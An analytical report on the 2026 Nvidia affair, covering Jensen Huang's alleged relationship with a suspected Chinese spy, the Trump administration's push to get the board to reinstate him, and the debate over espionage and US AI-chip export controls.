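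Another investor has sued the directors and senior executives, accusing them of making $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring warning signs about the affair, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*. The Korea Daily reported a derivative suit accusing Huang and the board of failures of oversight. It may be the same case. In a derivative suit, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, so any money the directors paid would go to Nvidia rather than to the investors who lost money on its shares.

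## How the White House intervened and the board reversed itself

On 12 November President Trump proposed a replacement for Huang. By 22 November he was lobbying Nvidia's directors to take Huang back, and his administration had told them that Huang was not a threat to national security. The directors voted to reinstate Huang that night. Trump says he persuaded them, while Nvidia says they reached the decision themselves after meeting Huang and hearing from officials.

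### The administration's position before the vote

Trump defended Huang on 31 October, two days after the first report of a Chinese spy plot. On 12 November, the day Nvidia announced the resignation, he said Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, should take over.

Reports differ on whether Trump was already working privately for Huang's return by then. *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back* (Madhani and Rugaber, 2026) says he began manoeuvring for it almost immediately after the resignation. The New York Times, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Directed Effort to Reinstate Nvidia Chief* (2026), reported that he decided only late in the following week to do whatever he could for Huang. His remark about Cook fits the second version better. But he later told CNBC that the directors were much easier to convince on 22 November than "a week and a half ago", which may mean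 that he had already tried.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposite side on 15 November. He wanted the board to find a chief executive from outside and called for a "dramatic shakeup", according to *Too big to fail* (Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt, 2026). He had also criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for inaction. Lutnick's department runs the export controls on AI chips, so Bessent's complaint about Nvidia was partly about Lutnick.

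The next day Trump said he "would certainly not mind" if the board reinstated Huang, who he said had "learned a big lesson". This contradicted his Treasury secretary, but Trump was not yet asking Nvidia to do anything. Jones turned Huang down a day later.

Bessent softened his position on 22 November, the day Trump publicly called for Huang's return. Curi and colleagues thought Huang's opponents in the administration now risked a backlash from the president. Bessent's change of tone is therefore weak evidence that he had changed his mind about Nvidia.

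### Why Trump wanted Huang back

Huang's allies told Trump that Huang was "too big to fail", a phrase usually applied to banks whose collapse would damage the whole economy. The argument became more persuasive as Nvidia's shares fell and the rest of the market fell with them. When an interviewer asked Trump whether the slide had influenced him, he answered, "Probably so, but the bigger impact was the long term" (Gioino, 2026, *'Totally involved'*).

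Madhani and Rugaber reported that one of his long-term worries was that a Chinese company might hire Huang. This risk was remote because Huang is an American citizen, and since October 2022 US rules have restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

The allies also appealed to Trump's distrust of the intelligence agencies. A Trump adviser told Curi and colleagues that the allies had tried to convince him that "deep staters" were working against Huang. Even if officials did leak the intelligence to hurt Huang, it could still be accurate. A senior administration official argued more convincingly that the intelligence had never established that Huang was compromised, had knowingly broken the law or had slept with a spy. Jensen Huang had admitted the affair, so the last point depends entirely on whether Alice Huang was a spy.

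Trump and Vice President JD Vance also had a policy reason. They saw Huang as an important champion of open models, which they thought would give Americans more control and lower costs than the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Trump's other reasons were more personal. Newspapers had reported his own infidelity, and Madhani and Rugaber wrote that he bristled at affairs being the reason Huang lost the company he had built. Trump also owned Nvidia shares worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. A headline in Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* (2026) put his possible gain from Huang's return at up to $15 million, which assumes he still held the shares. This does not show that he acted for money, but a president who lobbies a company he partly owns has a conflict of interest whatever his motive.

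### The weekend of 21 and 22 November

Nvidia's directors were divided before Trump stepped in. Semafor reported on 17 November that a faction of them was still pushing to bring Huang back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia's board before Jensen Huang's return*). Jones did not tell investors that day that the directors were unanimous about keeping Huang out. Huang's opponents on the board then lost a leading candidate for his job when Rene Haas, the head of Arm, signed a new contract.

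Huang's allies began lobbying within hours of his resignation, the Financial Times reported. *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed the newspaper's account, which named Travis Kalanick and Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood as members of the group. The names make the newspaper's earlier report of a "war room" more credible, because that report had relied on a single unnamed ally.

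One ally arranged a 45-minute call between Huang and Vance. The New York Times separately reported that Vance spoke privately with Huang over the weekend, after Trump returned from China and asked him to. These may be the same conversation. Either way, Huang was by then discussing his future directly with the vice president, while Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia, had no part in the talks. But one source told Curi and colleagues, "The President was pushing harder than Jensen."

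Trump said he had first consulted Todd Blanche, the attorney general, and Jay Clayton, his intelligence chief. "I had to go to them before I recommended this," he told the Times, explaining that he did not want to help Huang and then see prosecutors indict him. Political Wire's *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal account of 48 frantic hours in which Trump, Vance and other top officials passed Blanche's assurances on to board members.

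On Sunday 22 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that Huang's return would be "the best thing for the Company" and for the country (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). He also spoke to Huang, who promised to work harder than before. The directors met late that night and voted unanimously to bring Huang back, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. Nvidia announced the result on Monday morning, so the vote is usually dated 23 November.

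### Trump's account and Nvidia's

Accounts differ on whether Trump took part in the board meeting. Semafor reported that he dialled in to argue for Huang. Curi and colleagues wrote that he told CNBC he had done so. But Huamani and Madhani, who covered the same interview, wrote that he declined to say whether he had called in and answered, "Basically, I was represented at the board." He would not say who had represented him.

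Trump said he had spoken to the board "directly and indirectly" and added, "I convinced them." He could have done that by phoning directors one at a time. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, said the president was "totally involved", which confirms that he played a part but not that he joined the meeting. The main evidence for the call is therefore Semafor's anonymous sources.

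In its announcement, NVIDIA cited "input from senior levels of the United States government" only on national security and did not mention Trump. It said the rest of the decision followed "a series of discussions and meetings with Mr. Huang". Trump claimed much more influence, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

Both sides had reasons to tell the story their way. Trump enjoys taking credit, and Nvidia's directors have to show shareholders that they used their own judgment. Trump probably had more influence than the word "input" suggests, because the directors met within hours of his public appeal and several had heard from his officials that weekend. But the board already included supporters of Huang, and the shares had just fallen 14% in a day. Trump himself acknowledged that the falling price had made his task easier.

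### What the government assured the board

According to the Times, Vance tried to get the directors assurances that the administration did not consider Huang a danger to national security and that he faced no criminal charges. Trump later went further, citing Blanche as saying that the government had no evidence Huang had broken the law.

Someone who has broken no law can still be a security risk, for example because a foreign government could blackmail him. Blanche was well placed to tell the directors about charges, but less so to tell them whether Huang had given anything away to Alice Huang. Earlier that month, Blanche had said his department had reached no conclusion about whether she was a spy.

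Clayton could have advised on that, and Trump says he consulted him, but Clayton's answer is not publicly known. The Times reported that Trump went ahead despite concerns from his own national security agencies. When Trump described the assurance to CNBC, he qualified it with "at least with everything we know, and we know a lot".

*Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* (Mollman, 2026) pointed out that Nvidia named neither the officials nor the information they relied on. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked which officials were involved. Her question matters because a written assessment by intelligence officers would be much better evidence than a phone call from a politician who wanted Huang back.

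The board said it was confident that there was no risk before it had independent security advisers in place. Six days earlier, it had set up a committee on national security and promised to hire independent experts for it. Nvidia said on 23 November that the committee was still hiring lawyers, who would then hire the security advisers.

The administration has stood by its position. Sinkewicz (2026) reports in *Trump doubles down on support for Nvidia CEO amid national security concerns* that on 27 November Trump called Huang "absolutely fine" and said he had "a lot of information" to support that view. Three days later, White House officials played down the risk that security lapses at Nvidia had let advanced chips fall into the wrong hands, the Associated Press reported in *White House downplays security risk of Jensen Huang's affair* (2026).

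### The board's reasons and what had changed

Nvidia gave four reasons for the reversal.

| Reason given on 23 November | What Jones had said on 17 and 18 November | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| The directors were satisfied with Huang's candour | He cited a "lack of candor" to employees | The directors had questioned Huang, but did not publish his answers |
| They were satisfied with his ability to lead | He did not question it | Nothing about Huang himself |
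| His return posed no national security risk | He did not give security as a reason for the resignation | Officials had given their assurance |
| His return was in the best interests of stockholders, employees, partners and customers | The board did not intend to reinstate him | The shares had fallen sharply, Haas had become unavailable and Trump had asked for Huang |

The first reason matters most, because dishonesty was the directors' main complaint. Huang had denied the affair for 13 months, and they decided within days that he was now being open with them. They could have reached that judgment if he told them things they did not know, or confirmed things they had learned elsewhere. But their investigator, Joon Kim, had been working for less than two weeks, so they had few independent findings to check Huang's answers against.

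The assurance on security removed an obstacle that the directors had never publicly mentioned, though they may have worried about it in private. Reinstating Huang would have been hard if the government had objected. However, the public evidence for a security concern had grown when the Times reported Alice Huang's ties to China's defence industry on 20 November.

The fourth reason probably reflects the largest change. Directors who refused to reinstate Huang on 17 November had just seen excellent results and could hope that investors would accept his departure. By 20 November, investors seemed much less likely to accept it.

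On 17 November Jones told investors that Huang's behaviour was inconsistent with the code of conduct. In its announcement six days later, Nvidia did not mention the code or explain why it no longer considered the breach serious enough to end Huang's career there. The directors may have concluded that losing his job for 11 days was punishment enough, but they did not say so.

### The terms of Huang's return

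Huang immediately regained his positions as president, chief executive and director. Jones stayed on as chairman, so Huang now works with a board chair for the first time. Kress went back to being only chief financial officer.

The internal investigation continued, and the board said it would "proceed to conclusion" with Huang's support and cooperation. Trump also wanted Nvidia to keep investigating, but he described the subject as compliance with export controls, while Nvidia described it as a foreign intelligence effort that had targeted Huang. The scope of Kim's work therefore remained unclear.

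Nvidia also began looking for its first chief compliance officer, according to *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026). The officer will report to the board's nominating and governance committee. This is a sensible safeguard, because an officer who reported only to Huang would struggle to investigate him.

The announcement mentioned no pay cut, probation or limit on Huang's authority, and no protection for employees who had given evidence against him, though he was their boss again. Jones also said that the board had "every confidence" in Huang. The board had already expressed confidence in him on 8 November, days before he resigned, and its investigator had still not reported.

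These terms gave the organisers of Stand with Jensen their main demand, which was to have Huang back at work during the investigation.

### Directors' duties and government pressure

Directors of a Delaware company owe it and its shareholders two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit, not their own or anyone else's. Courts rarely overrule independent directors who have met both duties, so a shareholder who sued over the reversal would have to show more than that the decision was unwise.

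Nvidia's directors owe the president no such duty. They may still consider his wishes where these affect the company, and Trump's affect it a great deal. His administration decides which chips Nvidia can export, and federal agencies were investigating Megaspeed and Nvidia's accounts. A director could honestly conclude that staying on good terms with the White House would benefit shareholders. But reinstating Huang simply as a favour to Trump, at the shareholders' expense, would breach the duty of loyalty.

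In practice, a court would struggle to separate these motives. Trump spoke publicly of persuasion and assurances, not threats. But when a president has that much power over a company, its directors may wonder what he would do if they refused, even without a threat.

Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, thinks the government's assurance was one of the main reasons the board reversed itself. She told Rogelberg that the directors could have been liable for failing to oversee Huang, or for acquiescing in securities fraud, if they had not pushed him out. Once they were "no longer going to be legally vulnerable", she said, his return became inevitable.

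Trump's assurance probably reduced the directors' legal risk, because it lets them argue that they asked the government about the danger before they voted, but it protects them less than Lipton suggests. Trump spoke only about national security, though Rogelberg interpreted his remark as an apparent guarantee that the board would be exempt from liability, and a president cannot stop shareholders from suing directors in state court. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on company officers or on experts the company chose with reasonable care, which does not cover relying on a president campaigning for one outcome. The assurance also has no bearing on whether Nvidia misled investors in October.

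If Lipton is right about the directors' motives, her explanation is also awkward for them. They are supposed to decide based on what is best for Nvidia rather than their own risk of being sued, even if both considerations often lead to the same decision.

### Criticism of the reversal and replies to it

Governance experts told CBS News that the reversal had damaged the board's credibility and cast doubt on its commitment to enforcing Nvidia's rules. One of them saw a "lack of courage" (*Huang's return as Nvidia CEO raises questions about its board, experts said*, 2026). But Trump told CNBC he was happy that "the board had the courage to do the right thing" (Tangermann, *Donald Trump Joined an Nvidia Board Meeting*, 2026).

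The critics have the stronger case about courage. By 22 November the president, many investors and much of Silicon Valley wanted Huang back, so refusing him again would have taken more courage than agreeing. But directors have no duty to be brave, and a board that resists pressure in order to look consistent can do as much harm as one that gives in. The criticism about rules is harder to answer, because Nvidia's employees saw the board apply the code of conduct to Huang and then take him back without explaining how it now viewed the breach.

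Members of Congress focused on the government's role. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said the rush to reinstate Huang "underscores the need for Congress to act" and promised that Democrats would investigate the administration as well as Nvidia. Their victories in the midterm elections will give them more power to do so when the new Congress meets in January. Some lawmakers called the decision "reckless", according to CBS News' *Trump and tech leaders cheer Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026).

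Some Republicans were also concerned about Nvidia. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened the December hearing by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In the conservative magazine National Review, Wright (2026) called the episode a demonstration of the White House's "raw political power" but warned that congressional investigations could hurt both Trump and Vance (*Trump’s Bet on Jensen Huang and Nvidia Carries Political Risks*). A source close to Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called Huang's return a "big win" for Vance. It will stop being one if investigators find anything that makes the assurance look careless.

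Supporters of the reversal thought letting Huang go had been a mistake. Paul Graham, who founded the startup investor Y Combinator, posted on 20 November that everyone in tech agreed, "Except the board. But they are not in tech" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Graham was wrong about the directors, several of whom had made their careers in chip-design software, engineering or venture capital. He also exaggerated the agreement in the industry, since some Nvidia engineers had doubts about Huang's return.

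Dan Ives, an analyst at Yorkville Ives & Co., told Nolan that the board "knew it had no choice". That describes the pressure on the board more than it defends the decision, because directors can always choose when to act and on what conditions. A stronger defence is that the directors had learned something new from the fall in Nvidia's value, which suggested that many shareholders, who own the company, thought it was worth much less without Huang. Directors who learn that they have misjudged something so important should be willing to change course quickly, even if it embarrasses them.

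That is a good reason to reconsider Huang's future, but a weaker reason to decide it in a weekend. The directors could have announced that they were reconsidering, given Kim a deadline and asked their new security advisers to examine the government's assurance, though they would have risked more losses in the meantime. They could also have reinstated Huang immediately, on the published condition that he would leave if Kim found that he had lied to them again. That would have given investors most of what they wanted while still making his job depend on the investigation.

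## Commentary on Chinese spying and US AI chips

Most commentary on the espionage side of the case appeared between 9 and 14 November, before Huang testified and before prosecutors charged anyone with diverting chips through Megaspeed. Some writers blamed Chinese intelligence, others weak export controls, and others thought Americans were too quick to believe a spy story about a Chinese woman. Each explanation implied a different remedy, and Congress was considering new chip rules at the time.

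### China's interest in executives

In *The Nvidia Honeypot*, published on the political site Lincoln Square on 11 November, Figliuzzi (2026) argued that the case fitted a long Chinese campaign to take American technology. He is a retired assistant director of the FBI who once headed its counterintelligence work. A honeypot is a scheme in which a spy uses romance or sex to get information or material for blackmail.

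His claims about China's general record are well supported. He cites estimates that intellectual property theft and economic espionage cost the US economy between $225 billion and $600 billion a year, with China as the main culprit. But he then treats as settled the contested claim that Alice Huang was an asset of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. China's record can justify an investigation, but it can't prove that she was a spy.

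The estimates also measure theft, whereas the companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips paid for them. A buyer with enough money and a convincing front company doesn't need a relationship with the chief executive. If Chinese intelligence did target Jensen Huang, it more likely wanted information, such as Nvidia's plans or Trump's thinking on exports, than chips.

Figliuzzi's complaint that Trump ignored the threat is stronger, because officials could have warned Huang without being certain about her. Huang told Congress that nobody warned him. Asked on 23 November whether her alleged contacts with China's spy agency were a security problem, Trump replied, "China speaks to everybody," and added, "That doesn't make them bad," according to The Economist's *Donald Trump’s China policy satisfies neither hawks nor doves* (2026).

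### Export controls rather than one man's conduct

Newsweek published Tatlow's *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer* (2026) the day after Nvidia announced the resignation. Tatlow argued that the affairs "were never the point" and that the scandal was really about export controls that had become too soft. The Trump administration had relaxed them in 2025 after heavy lobbying by Nvidia, angering many people in the national security establishment.

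The relaxation and the lobbying are well documented, but they don't explain the Megaspeed case very well. Tatlow cites company records showing that Megaspeed's assets grew 90-fold in 2024, to $2.98 billion, while Joe Biden was president. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, six months before Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200. If Megaspeed diverted chips, it probably did much of that under the older, stricter rules, which suggests the problem was poor enforcement more than too narrow a ban.

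She also notes that hundreds of thousands of chips were stuck in Hong Kong, unable to enter mainland China, which complicates her own case. She thinks the Communist Party may care less about American chips than Washington assumes.

Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, started from the same point but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Writing on 12 November for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, he accepted that the US should keep advanced chips from China's military, but wanted targeted enforcement instead of sweeping new restrictions. China already wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2025 the authorities reportedly told state-funded data centres to use domestic AI chips, and in January 2026 they discouraged purchases of the H200. He argued that if Congress cut off more sales, it would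 help Beijing build the domestic chip industry it wants.

This argument depends mainly on China's industrial policy, so it holds whether or not Alice Huang was a spy. Its weakness is that American restrictions may change little if Beijing is already steering buyers away from Nvidia. Tatlow adds that Nvidia can sell the same chips elsewhere. The company's forecast supports her, since it predicted record revenue while assuming no sales of data-centre computing products to China. Castro's best answer is that Chinese AI developers still want Nvidia's chips, even though their government doesn't want them to depend on the company. Tighter rules would then push reluctant customers towards Nvidia's Chinese competitors, and the cost to Nvidia might take years to appear.

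Castro is more convincing about enforcement. He reports that US officials inspecting a Malaysian facility in 2024 found Nvidia hardware still in boxes instead of installed in a data centre. The scheme that prosecutors described in December, with hidden customers and dummy servers, was already illegal without a wider ban.

### An unproven claim and the people it affects

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) warned that it was too early to draw any policy conclusion from the spying claim. Hannas takes Chinese technology collection seriously and co-edited a book on it with Tatlow. In *Espionage, AI, and the Risks of Strategic Overreaction*, which CSET published on 11 November 2026, they wrote that the allegations did not prove that anyone had transferred Nvidia's technology or that export controls had failed. Spying,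 smuggling, conflicts of interest and personal misconduct can overlap, but each needs separate evidence and a separate remedy.

Hannas and Chang's caution still looked justified a month later, when prosecutors had charged a man with diverting servers for Megaspeed but nobody with spying on Huang. The best argument against their caution is that counterintelligence evidence rarely becomes public, so a government that always waited for public proof would usually act too late. Hannas and Chang partly accept this, since they also warn that reacting too little can expose sensitive technology. Congress can also tighten chip rules on the smuggling evidence alone, without resolving the questions about Alice Huang.

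In *The US Government Has a Track Record of Falsely Accusing People*, published in Futurism on 13 November, Wilkins (2026) was more suspicious of the officials. He agreed that Nvidia had good reason to remove Huang for his affairs, but thought the spying claim deserved as much scrutiny as the infidelity. He relied on the case of Anming Hu, a Chinese-Canadian scientist who lost his job at the University of Tennessee after federal agents wrongly suspected him of spying. The FBI followed him for nearly two years, and he was eventually cleared of all six charges.

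Wilkins gets some details wrong. He writes that two trials ended in acquittals, but the first ended in a mistrial, and a judge later acquitted Hu. Hu was also charged with fraud and making false statements about his ties to a Chinese university, not with espionage. The case shows that American investigators can pursue a spying theory for years without evidence to support it, but not how often they do. It also reveals little about Alice Huang, whose case reportedly involves surveillance that the public can't assess.

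Other people worried about the effect on Asian Americans who had nothing to do with Nvidia. April Moh, a marketing executive and board member of the civil rights group Stand with Asian Americans, said women in technology had told her that colleagues questioned their laptop security when they visited China. Someone had jokingly asked another woman whether she was a spy. Misa Chien, who founded a network for Asian American women leaders, said the news would affect how people saw successful Asian women whether or not the allegation was true. Both spoke to the Associated Press for ABC News' *Asian American women feel the impact of Nvidia CEO affair scandal* (2026), published on 19 November.

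These are anecdotes, and nobody has measured whether such incidents became more common. The writer May-lee Chai traced the stereotype to the Page Act of 1875, which singled out Asian women as likely prostitutes, and to the "dragon lady" of early Hollywood films. On 30 November, KQED's *For Some Asian Americans in Tech, Nvidia Scandal Ignites Fears of Blame* (2026) covered fears that suspicion would spread to other Asian American technology workers.

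This is a reason for companies to base their rules on conduct, not a reason for investigators to ignore Alice Huang. A rule requiring executives to disclose relationships with customers would have caught Jensen Huang's affair, and it would apply equally to an affair with a customer from Texas.

### Beijing's argument about a blockade

China's foreign ministry denied the allegation. On 12 November its spokeswoman Mao Ning also told the US to stop using invented spy stories as "a pretext for imposing a technological blockade", according to The Straits Times' *US using spy claims related to Nvidia’s Jensen Huang* (2026). She said China's progress came from its own innovation and open cooperation.

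The state-run newspaper Global Times had made a fuller case three days earlier in *Is investigation into Jensen Huang about counter-espionage* (2026), which argued that the public had seen no hard evidence, that the press relied on anonymous sources and that Huang's Chinese heritage had turned ordinary business ties into grounds for suspicion. It also pointed to American politics. Senator Elizabeth Warren had long wanted Huang to testify about Nvidia's business in China, and Democrats had just won control of Congress, which would make it easier to compel him.

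Some of this is right. The public evidence for spying was thin, and politicians did use the case to argue for tighter controls. On the day Nvidia announced the resignation, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, called on Congress to put export controls in the annual defence bill. But the claim about ordinary business ties doesn't fit a chief executive who hid an affair with a customer's executive for more than a year.

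The larger problem with the "pretext" theory is that the push for chip controls began before the spy stories. The US had restricted chip sales to China since 2022. In July, more than three months before the first spy story, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers were already moving to add three export control measures aimed at China to the defence bill. Lawmakers may have found the scandal useful, but they were pursuing controls without it, and as Hannas and Chang point out, an allegation can be politically useful without being invented.

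Beijing also argues as if Washington had a single policy. President Trump had allowed H200 sales, defended Huang and helped him get his job back. According to The Star's *Will Nvidia former CEO Jensen Huang’s affair become another ‘spy balloon’ saga* (2026), analysts thought US hardliners could exploit the allegations, and one warned of a diplomatic freeze like the one after the 2023 Chinese spy balloon. The US secretary of state postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon, but Trump went to China as planned in November 2026.

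### The proposed changes and how far they had got

Congress had several bills to choose from, all of them older than the scandal.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China and give Congress a chance to block them | Cleared for the defence bill, but not law |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to check where advanced chips are after export | Under consideration for the defence bill in November, but not law |
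| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign customers use through the cloud | Not law, but the Commerce Department had announced a similar change |

The AI OVERWATCH Act had advanced furthest. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export control bills to the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). His was the last approval lawmakers needed to release the text. The act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would not necessarily end sales of the older H200, which the government still allowed case by case. Castro describes another provision that would give Congress advance notice of some sales and let it stop them by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, so Congress would usually need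 two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale he wanted.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers like to attach other measures to it. A president who dislikes the chip rules would have to veto the whole bill to stop them. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that Trump might have to bargain.

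The Chip Security Act most closely addresses what prosecutors say happened at Megaspeed. Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group, supports the bill as a way to keep chips sold abroad from ending up in China. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), companies could check a chip's location through inspections, written assurances or signals sent to the chip.

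In the signal method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Mainland China is about twice as far. A slow answer proves little, because the network may be busy. Still, a dummy server that might fool a careless inspector couldn't answer at all. The method also works only if smugglers can't copy the secret key that identifies each chip.

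The chip industry has resisted the idea. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objected that a location feature could give hackers a new way into the chips. The risk is real but probably depends on the design, since a chip that only answers a timing signal gives an attacker less to exploit than one that accepts remote commands.

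The executive branch had moved faster than Congress. By 29 November the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies, according to Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026). Nvidia announced larger export control and national security programmes on 30 November, the day before Huang's House interview (Dille, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026).

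These chip bills would not address the personal side of the case. In *The Chinese Honey Trap at NVIDIA*, Buma (2026) called for preventive counterintelligence. Drawing on his FBI career, he argued that people with knowledge and influence are often more valuable targets than documents or computer networks. For a company like Nvidia, preventive counterintelligence could mean vetting senior executives, requiring them to report close foreign contacts, and having the government warn them about suspected spies. A warning would have been the cheapest of these measures. It might have worked even if officials were wrong about Alice Huang, because it would have given Jensen Huang a reason to tell his board about her.
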